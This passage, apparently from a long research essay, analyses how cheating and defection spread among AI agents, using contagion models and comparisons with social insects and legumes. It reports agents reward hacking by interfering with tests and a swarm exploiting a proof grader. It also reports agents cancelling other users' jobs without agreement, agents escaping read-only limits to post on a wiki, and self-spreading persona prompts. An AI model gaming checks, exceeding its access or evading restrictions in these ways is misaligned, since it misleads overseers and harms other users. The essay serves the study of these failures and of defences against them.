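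GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the Western models in these pairs, yet its Selfish version took over two of the three games in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the conflicting results. Group size seems a likelier cause, because an agent in a pair can stop cooperating with a defector alone, while an agent in an anonymous group can only stop cooperating with everyone. Running the pairwise game with 512 agents and the imitation rule would settle the question. Other rules of the game also matter. In *CoopEval* (2026), selection among models led to cooperation in 90–100% of outcomes once agents had mechanisms such as contracts to support it.

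### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model may cooperate in such games out of habit, regardless of the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a collective risk game with six players, who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below the target of 120, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability *p*. If all six give 20 in total, each keeps 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only if *p* is above one half.

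In groups made up of a single model, four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk, from 10% to 100%. At zero risk, giving wasted the money, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, and Grok 4.20 gave 37 of its 40 units. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

The prompt accounts for part of this. It called the loss a disaster and never told the agents their goal. Neutral wording made little difference, but when Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk. Both still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. A very cautious player might do the same, so that result alone doesn't prove that they contribute out of habit. However, when asked separately, several models could work out which choice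 paid more, and their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread by imitation. They too set β to 1, but left payoffs in the game's own units, which made selection far stronger than in the 512-user study. An agent copies a rival that is 5 units ahead with 99% probability. The result depended on population size. With six agents, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tends to give 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. With 30 agents in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was moderate or high. Gemini almost always gives exactly its share.

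In a small population, selection can favor an agent that makes its group miss the target. Suppose that five Gemini agents give 20 units each and one Qwen agent gives 18. The pool holds 118 units and misses the target. At a risk of 90%, the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 units on average and each Gemini agent keeps 2.0. If this group is the whole population, the Qwen agent has the highest payoff and the others copy it. A larger population also includes agents from groups of six Gemini players, which met the target and kept 20 units per agent, far more than Qwen's 2.2. In the six-agent population, selection reduced the share of games that met the target at this risk to 47%, compared with 76% if someone picked the model at random.

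Cooperators did better in a larger population here but worse in larger groups in Willis and colleagues' study. These findings are compatible because a larger population allows selection between groups, while a larger group makes it harder to see what each member does.

In both studies, the strategies and habits came from training and prompting, and selection only changed how common each one was. No strategy became greedier over the 2,000 generations. If cooperators win such a contest, it may be only because developers had already trained cooperative models. To show that selection produces a disposition, an experiment would have to let strategies change as they are copied, as Vallinder and Hughes did, and compare the result with random copying.

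Even trained dispositions can vary with the setup. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which all payoffs were multiplied by anything from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling the payoffs doesn't change which move is better, but it changed cooperation substantially, and in opposite directions for different models. Cooperation also varied with the prompt's language. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. An experiment with one set of payoffs and English prompts might therefore have a different winner if either were changed.

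### Bad results without selection

Agents can waste a shared resource even when nobody is copying the successful ones. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), frontier models harvested apples from a common orchard and exhausted it in every trial. All except Claude Opus 5.5 performed close to a purely greedy baseline.

Individual learning can make matters worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents built on very small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple identical agents did, but these groups almost never overloaded it when it could serve clearly more than half.

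With room for just one agent, a group that learned and also formed factions overloaded the resource 92% of the time. The simple agents would overload it only about 26% of the time, but this comparison favors them because Johnson gave each one a one-in-seven chance of trying to use the resource. That matches the capacity exactly, and real devices might not know the capacity. The experiment also doesn't copy agents, so it concerns how they adapt to one another and not which of them spread.

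The most realistic tests are in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the value of the best plan, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. Separate agents also did worse when they shared a queue for merging code and when they arranged group orders and bookings. In a fully booked clinic, they did worse mainly when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

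Much of this was poor coordination rather than defection. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request. Somebody nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Someone who saw only the poor totals might have blamed selfish agents and tried to punish them, which would not have got messages to the ordering agent in time.

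In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the records. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that compared only totals might choose the agents that interfere.

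Individual users might also choose agents that cancel other people's jobs, if those agents finish more of their own users' jobs. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test this, but their setting would allow it. A researcher could record how much each user's own agent got done, let users imitate one another between nights, and see whether cancelling jobs spreads further than when users copy at random.

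## How cheating spreads by imitation among agents

In Willis and colleagues' study, simulated users compared payoffs before imitating one another. Agents that work together can also learn to cheat just by reading each other's code, notes and messages, so a cheating method can spread through a population in minutes.

A cheating method that agents can copy spreads in a similar way to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another, sometimes of a different species, without dividing. Some plasmids spread even though they slow their hosts' growth. Parasites also pass between unrelated hosts. To predict how common a plasmid or parasite will become, a biologist has to know how easily it moves between hosts as well as how its hosts fare. Predicting the spread of a cheating method likewise requires knowing how easily agents can copy it and how the agents that use it fare.

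### A threshold for contagion

A simple model from epidemiology shows when such a method spreads. Suppose that *k* other agents see a cheater's work in each round, that each honest agent among them copies the cheat with probability *p*, and that a cheater goes back to honest work with probability *g*. If cheaters make up a share *x* of a large, well-mixed population, their share changes each round by

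Δ*x* = *kpx*(1 − *x*) − *gx*

While cheating is rare, 1 − *x* is close to 1, so the share grows if *kp* is greater than *g*. The ratio *R* = *kp*/*g* is the average number of agents that one cheater converts before it stops. If *R* is below 1, cheating dies out. If *R* is above 1, cheating spreads until it levels off at a share of 1 − 1/*R*.

For example, suppose that in each round six agents see each cheater's work, one in ten of them copies it, and one in five cheaters stops cheating. Then *R* is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Cheating grows by 40% a round at first and levels off at two-thirds of the population. Now suppose that principals also replace another three in ten cheaters with honest agents each round. *R* falls to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so cheating still spreads, but it levels off at about a sixth of the population.

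Agents that never copy cheats protect the others. If two-thirds of the agents in the first version of the example never copied cheats, each cheater would convert only one other agent on average and cheating would stop growing, by the same arithmetic that vaccination programmes rely on.

Honest work can also displace cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied chains of coding agents in which each agent read programs written by the one before it. The agents read only programs that had passed the tests, but some had done so by interfering with the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

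Suppose that an agent reads *k* passing programs, of which a small fraction *x* are cheats. The chance that one of the programs is a cheat is about *kx*. If the agent then cheats with probability θ, cheats make up a fraction *kx*θ of all attempts, while honest programs that pass make up a fraction *u*. The next agent reads only passing programs, and about *k*θ*x*/*u* of those are cheats. The share of cheats therefore grows if

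*R* = *k*θ/*u* > 1

With five programs to read and θ = 0.1, *R* is 0.56 if agents honestly solve 90% of the problems and 1.67 if they solve 30%. Agents equally inclined to copy would therefore spread cheating on hard problems but not on easy ones.

Hu and colleagues trained two small open-weight models until they cheated, then showed the models' programs to agents running fourteen other models. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the original cheater had left, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. When the trained models wrote plans instead of code, other models carried out the cheats in those plans, one of them on as many as 41% of problems.

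The cheats changed as they spread. In the chains of Gemini agents, the programs acquired comments that justified the cheat, and these became more common and more persuasive with each step. The new versions also led other models to cheat more often. After seeing ten programs from the original cheater, Qwen3-235B went on to cheat on 16% of the problems it failed at first. After seeing ten from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain, it cheated on 79%. Gemini is much better at programming than the original cheater, which might explain part of the difference.

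### The Google DeepMind swarm

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an unplanned outbreak of cheating among 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had asked the agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to see how a swarm collaborates. The agents could use a bulletin board and private messages, and the system added every proof the grader accepted to a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit.

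The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had proved 37 of the conjectures. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved. Its false proofs went into the library automatically. Other agents looking there for good techniques worked out the trick and wrote it into their own notes, and some later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures.

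Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine, called exploiters, ignored the rule, and five converts refused at first but then cheated. Another 24 were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and protested but couldn't stop the others. The remaining 62 never noticed the cheating.

The number of cheaters grew from one to 14 in 27 minutes, doubling about every seven minutes on average. Apart from the agent that found the flaw, 37 agents apparently noticed the cheating, and 13 of them, about one in three, joined in. The 62 that noticed nothing might have split the same way if the conjectures had lasted longer. Unlike a contact in the simple model, a single library entry can reach every agent, and it stays in the library even if its author stops cheating.

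The rule for giving credit put honest agents at a disadvantage. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture got permanent credit for it, so an accepted false proof took away other agents' chance of credit. An agent that began an hour-long proof at 12:15 would have finished after every conjecture had been claimed. If every agent could have earned credit for every conjecture, cheaters would still have gained, but honest agents would have lost nothing by continuing their proofs.

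Agents that switched to cheating gave reasons that fit this account. One saw that others had gone unpunished and decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Clark, in *Import AI 472*, writes that some agents switched after cheaters had repeatedly got credit ahead of their genuine proofs. The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in independent runs. Even so, the case study can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of seeing a method that worked, because the agents were exposed to both at once.

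Agents can also create unintended channels for imitation. Clark describes 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, in an incident that began in mid-June 2026. The agents were only supposed to read the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to ask for answers and share ways around their restrictions. The Next Web notes that another group of agents set up a hidden channel before breaking into Hugging Face. A company that limits contact between its agents may therefore overestimate how isolated they are.

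### What makes an agent copy a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) directly tested the effect of seeing a cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running six commercial models, and most of the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

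When Vaid ran agents alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team kept a record of every member's latest program and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

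These first cheats arose on their own, and a problem that tempts one agent may well tempt its teammates too, so the gap between 94% and 4% could overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
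| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one cheat was enough to make most agents cheat, although Luna's cheating rate was already 44% without one. Additional cheats raised the rate by less. If each cheat had the same independent chance of persuading a Terra agent, three would have raised Terra's rate to about 89%, but it rose only to 68%. Apparently, some agents don't cheat however many examples they see, or some problems make cheating less tempting.

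Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Other Anthropic models did copy cheats in a study by Hu and colleagues. When given ten programs to read, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 85% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. The two studies used different models and cheats. A model may also have a low rate because it doesn't know how to carry out the cheat, but that seems unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, since it understood the problem well enough to report it.

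Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may supply a method that works. Several of the experiments with Luna help to separate the two:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A working cheat with no author | 20% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat without a label | 64% |
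| A teammate's accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

Agents cheated somewhat more when they had only a method for cheating, and more still when they had only a hint that cheating was permitted. Nearly all of them cheated when they had both. In their written reasoning, agents often gave as their reason that the earlier cheat had been accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

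The rows come from different experiments, and small details of the setup mattered a lot. Agents copied cheats that other agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. In the experiment with lone agents, every cheater wrote its own program, so they were passing on the idea of cheating rather than specific code, which software that looks for identical files would miss.

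The problems in these experiments were also unusually favourable to cheating, because no honest program could pass. In Hu and colleagues' formula, *u* was zero, so every program that passed had cheated. Cheating should spread less where the tests are sound and agents can usually pass them honestly.

### Networks, new tasks and fresh agents

To test whether cheating would spread beyond one team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct programs, and let the other 191 decide for themselves. On one problem, 11% of these 191 agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later if the honest agents stayed silent, an increase of about 40% a round. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour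 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of the early cheats must have come from agents that hadn't seen another agent cheat, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours and 11% of the network's 191 free agents is about 21. Seeing honest agents fail may have prompted some of these cheats. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

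On a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, even though these networks also contained a planted cheater. If the 2% figure includes these submissions, as it seems to, it understates how often agents cheated on the first problem without an example to follow. The experiments that planted cheats in some agents' records but not in others are better evidence of how much one agent influences another.

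Cheating also carried over to new tasks, but only while the agent remembered the old one. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the contagion model, starting a new conversation acts much like raising *g*, the rate at which agents abandon cheating.

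A behaviour is more likely to survive such a change if an agent saves it where the next conversation will load it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. They developed the messages by repeatedly having a model rewrite the ones that spread best. In one set of tests, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files.

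If agents pass an idea on in a fraction *p* of their meetings, it spreads when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others. Messages that carried out a particular action reached the next agent in 55% of meetings if the carrier had saved them in a file that loads at the start of every session, and in 17% if it had saved them elsewhere. For the message to spread, a carrier would therefore need to meet about two other agents in the first case and about six in the second. In the DeepMind swarm, the agent that found the flaw recorded it in its own memory as something to keep for future runs.

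Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that some messages kept spreading after losing their original content. As agents retold them in their own words, the ideology faded but the instruction to pass the message on survived. In *Thought Virus*, by contrast, a bias planted in one of six agents weakened as it spread but did not disappear.

So far, these messages seem to spread better in the laboratory than outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on, and agents with a task often forgot to. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not breed a successful message for a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, unless they combined it with an ordinary computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but none that spread very successfully.

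### Personas that users pass on

People can also carry behaviour from one AI system to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, September 2025) described chatbot personas that claimed to be conscious, talked about spirals and recursion, and encouraged users to spread them. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half produced such a persona.

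Most cases began with GPT-4o, but users moved the personas to models from several other companies. In a 2026 update, *Parasitic AI* (CivAI), Lopez reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026).

These figures are rough. They come mainly from one researcher who read hundreds of accounts, and they leave out people who kept their personas private. Similar personas aren't always copies. Lopez got Google's Gemma 3 4B to behave the same way, although its training data ended in August 2024, before the personas became common. Posts also fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, which suggests that many personas came from one model responding similarly to many people. Users did pass some of them on, but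 nobody knows what proportion.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs, and gets the user to help it spread. By the definition used here, such a persona defects against its principal. One reader objected that the users may be trying to help what they believe is a conscious being, which would be misguided altruism rather than infection. Lopez replied that the users' good motives don't change what the personas do to them. Both can be right, since people can willingly spread something that harms them.

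*Persona Parasitology* argues that what gets copied is a pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A sincerely friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms people. How much harm the pattern does should depend on how it spreads. A pattern that relies on a long relationship with one user does better if that user stays well, while one that spreads through text in training data needs the user only until the text is online. Similarly, a cheat in a shared library can keep spreading after a principal drops the agent that put it there.

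The essay also predicts that the personas will split into distinct strains that spread in different ways. According to the essay, similar personas in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Lopez's update and TechRepublic's article from August 2026 report a decline but no split.

### Copying what pays and copying what is seen

Whether the spread of a behaviour by imitation counts as selection depends partly on how one counts descendants. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents cheat, and that 20 do a round later because ten honest agents have copied them. If every agent has one descendant, itself, then all have a fitness of 1, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole increase of 10 percentage points. If an imitator instead counts as a descendant of the agent it copied, cheaters have an average of 2 descendants each and honest agents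 have 0.89, so the covariance is 0.10 and the transmission term is zero.

Agents might copy cheating because it brings rewards or because they have seen it, and the difference matters in practice. If they copy what brings rewards, as Willis and colleagues assumed, cheating should stop spreading once the rewards stop. If they copy whatever they see, it could keep spreading, and a company would have to remove the examples too.

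There is evidence that agents cheat both because cheating works and because they copy other agents. The agents in the DeepMind swarm that switched to cheating did so when honest work stopped earning credit. The agents that cheated after watching honest teammates fail were also responding to what works, since they had no cheat to copy. But in one of Vaid's experiments, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected.

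Even that result doesn't show that agents copy a cheat merely because they have seen it. Vaid's agents could run the visible tests themselves and find out that a rejected cheat still passed them. A clearer experiment would plant a forbidden trick that doesn't work. If agents tested it and still copied it, payoffs could not be the reason.

Hu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of selection. For each task, an orchestrator (a model that assigns work to others) chose one of four coding agents after seeing their earlier programs and how often these had passed. One of the four was a model trained until it cheated. In a control, the researchers replaced it with a version that hadn't learned to cheat, with the same name, listed size and listed cost. Several orchestrators chose the cheating version more often than the non-cheating one, even though their instructions were to get tasks solved correctly.

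If a company copied or kept its agents according to how much work they received, the cheating agent would have higher fitness than the honest version. It would also produce more of the programs that other agents read. In the contagion model, if twice as many agents see each cheater's work, *R* doubles, so a cheat that would otherwise die out could spread.

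## Policing and sanctions

Cheating no longer benefits the cheater if other members of the group, or an authority over it, take away the gain. Biologists call this policing. It keeps most workers from cheating in many colonies of bees and wasps, and some plants do something similar to the bacteria in their roots. Groups of AI agents often notice cheating and object to it. In experiments so far, though, they have rarely had the power to stop it, and many don't punish cheaters when they can.

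### Insects and plants

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays eggs gains sons, while the colony loses some of its labour. Other workers find and eat most of these eggs, so workers' sons make up only about 0.1% of the males in a normal colony.

Relatedness partly explains why honeybee workers eat each other's eggs. A worker shares half its genes with a son and a quarter with a brother, so it would do best to lay its own eggs. Its relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. With *k* mates, the average is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), which is 3/8 for one mate, 1/4 for two and 0.15 for ten. Honeybee queens usually have at least ten mates, so a worker gains by eating a sister's egg and raising a brother instead.

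*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists long neglected a second explanation for policing, which is that colonies lose efficiency when workers reproduce. This loss can explain why workers in one ant species attack nestmates that start to reproduce. Relatedness can't explain the attacks because all the workers in a colony are clones, equally related to everyone's offspring.

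*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp to test whether policing deters workers from laying eggs. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. More workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness were restraining them. Ten species are a small sample, and the two patterns aren't independent, because closely related workers also police less. Still, the results suggest that workers refrain from laying eggs largely because of policing.

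Policing can also prevent cheating by removing the incentive for it altogether, as Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) showed in *When Resistance Is Useless*. If the other workers will eat nearly every egg a worker lays, that worker does better by helping to raise the queen's offspring.

In plants, one species can police cheaters in another. Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules, and feed them in exchange for nitrogen that the bacteria take from the air and turn into a form the plant can use. Supplying nitrogen uses resources that a strain could otherwise put into its own growth. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), forced a normally helpful strain to "cheat" by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and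 to single nodules, and found that soybeans penalise bacteria that supply no nitrogen. Because the strain was the same throughout, the plants must have been responding to the bacteria's behaviour rather than their strain.

Some cheaters escape sanctions because the plant treats a nodule as a unit. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that lupine nodules in the field often contain several strains. A poor strain can therefore share a nodule with a good one, and soybeans only partly penalise nodules with middling output. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026) also found that peas penalise whole nodules rather than single cells. Not all legumes seem to sanction partners this way. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found no sign that plants rewarded better bacteria with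 larger nodules once these had formed, and suggests that plants recognise good partners earlier, by their chemical signals. Like the pea plant, a company that judges agents only by their team's results will penalise a defector's teammates along with the defector.

### How much policing is enough

In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), the biologist Steven Frank worked out how strong policing has to be. He wanted to know how early replicators could have formed cells when a parasite among them could take the benefits without contributing. His model applies to any group whose members compete for shares of what they produce together.

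Let *z* be a member's selfishness, from 0 to 1, and let *Z* be the average for its group. The member's share of the group's output is proportional to *z*/*Z*, and the output itself is 1 − *Z*, so its fitness is

*w* = (*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

If everyone has the same level of selfishness *z* and a slightly more selfish variant appears, the average selfishness in its group rises by *r* times the variant's own increase, where *r* is relatedness. Per unit of extra selfishness, the variant's share of the group's output grows by a fraction (1 − *r*)/*z*, while that output shrinks by a fraction *r*/(1 − *z*). Selfishness stops evolving when these two fractions are equal, at *z* = 1 − *r*. At a relatedness of 0.5, selfishness settles at 0.5. In random teams of ten, where relatedness is 0.1, it settles at 0.9, and the team produces only a tenth of what it could.

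Now suppose that policing removes a fraction *a* of the private gain and costs nothing. The balance becomes

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*)

With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, this becomes 0.1/*z* = 0.5/(1 − *z*), so selfishness falls from 0.5 to 1/6 (about 0.17). In random teams of ten, the same policing lowers selfishness only from 0.9 to 0.64. Policing would have to remove about 98% of the gain to bring those teams down to 0.17.

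This calculation assumes that an attempt to cheat harms the group even when it fails. If policing also prevents the harm, members have less reason to hold back, and attempted selfishness rises to 0.83. Policing blocks four-fifths of it, so the harm done is the same as before, 0.17. The number of attempted cheats is therefore a poor measure of how well policing works. A company might see its agents trying to cheat more often after it introduced a check, even though the check was working.

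### Who pays for it

Suppose that policing prevents harm, but a member policing at full strength gives up a fraction *c* of its share. In a group with no policing yet, adding a little increases output by a fraction *rz*/(1 − *z*) per unit of policing, as seen by the member that provides it. When *z* = 1 − *r*, this equals 1 − *r*, so policing spreads if *c* < 1 − *r*. At a relatedness of 0.5, members will evolve to police if policing at full strength takes less than half their share, but at 0.9 only if it takes less than a tenth.

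Policing spreads more easily among distant relatives because they are more selfish to begin with, so there is more damage to prevent. Frank (1996) called this result surprising. He also found that small differences in vigour can change which group members contribute to policing.

Enforcement is itself a public good, because agents that don't help punish defectors still benefit when others do. Free-riding on enforcement is therefore a second dilemma on top of the first. In the earlier example of five coding agents, the one that never writes in the shared file earns 4 units and the other four earn 2 each. Suppose that any agent can spend 1 unit to reduce another's earnings by 3, which are common terms in laboratory games. If one cooperator punishes the defector, both are left with 1 unit, while the three bystanders keep 2. If the defector then starts writing entries, all five earn 3 a round,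 and the bystanders gain as much from the change as the punisher does.

The group can reduce this problem by sharing the burden of punishment. If each of the four cooperators gives up a quarter of a unit, they keep 1.75 each and the defector still has 1. The group can also punish bystanders, as some agents did in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025). But defectors still took over in that study by the second iteration when the experimenters didn't specify the losses from punishment, apparently because the language model set penalties too small to outweigh the gain from defecting.

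The dilemma disappears if one party does the enforcing and gets the benefit, as with a soybean plant or a company that owns all five coding agents. The company's team earns 12 units a round when one agent defects and 15 when all five contribute, so the company gains from any check that makes the defector contribute and uses up less than 3 units a round. Companies whose agents share a resource with other companies' agents still face the second dilemma, because each would prefer that another did the checking.

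### Warnings and reviewers

The 24 whistleblowers in the DeepMind swarm began policing without being asked. According to The Next Web, one audited the library and told three peers that the accepted proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, posted a warning, filed a bug report and quit the simulation. Others staged a boycott or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. But none of them could delete a false proof or cancel credit, and nobody read messages sent to the complaints address until the run was over. Agents that quit or joined a boycott also gave up their own chance of credit.

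The DeepMind researchers argue that fixing the grader isn't enough, because agents search for flaws faster and more persistently than people repair them. They also point out that the cheat and the warnings travelled through the same channels. Cutting off those channels would have left the whistleblowers with nothing to audit.

Vaid tested whether warnings reduce cheating. When some honest agents in the networks of 256 agents posted messages saying that the test was faulty, 12% of the agents that were free to choose had cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams that had seen one cheater's work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two.

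Those warnings came before the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Agents seem to trust the system's verdict over a teammate's objection, which may be reasonable in general, since teammates can also be wrong. A whistleblower therefore has to warn other agents before the grader accepts the cheat. In the swarm that was impossible, because the system published each accepted proof automatically.

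Vaid also tried a reviewer, a second AI agent that read each program and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated (34%). In a separate experiment, 96% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. So rejection helps considerably, but it leaves the cheat in the record for other agents to read.

In a company that copies the agents with the most accepted work, such a reviewer would remove almost all of the cheaters' advantage. It does less to stop agents from imitating cheaters, and publicly punishing the first cheater doesn't solve that problem either. Some of Vaid's records included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the teammate's work, along with a penalty for the teammate. Even with this note, 68% of agents copied the cheat.

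Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. A further remedy, which nobody has tested yet, would be to delete rejected cheats from the record rather than just mark them, much as worker bees eat eggs laid by other workers.

### Whose job it is

Agents may also fail to police because each leaves it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

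No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

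Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close it. These are the estimated gains over the ordinary team, averaged across the models, and the part of each gain that is explained by whether any agent tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it:

| Change | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Part explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
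| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Designated safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from group chat could be due to chance. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document apparently worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

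Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. These failures resemble the second dilemma, because a duty shared by all eight agents gives each of them a reason to leave it to the others. The programmers weren't defectors, though, since they gained nothing by ignoring the problem. They mostly kept to their assigned tasks, which is usually what their principals want.

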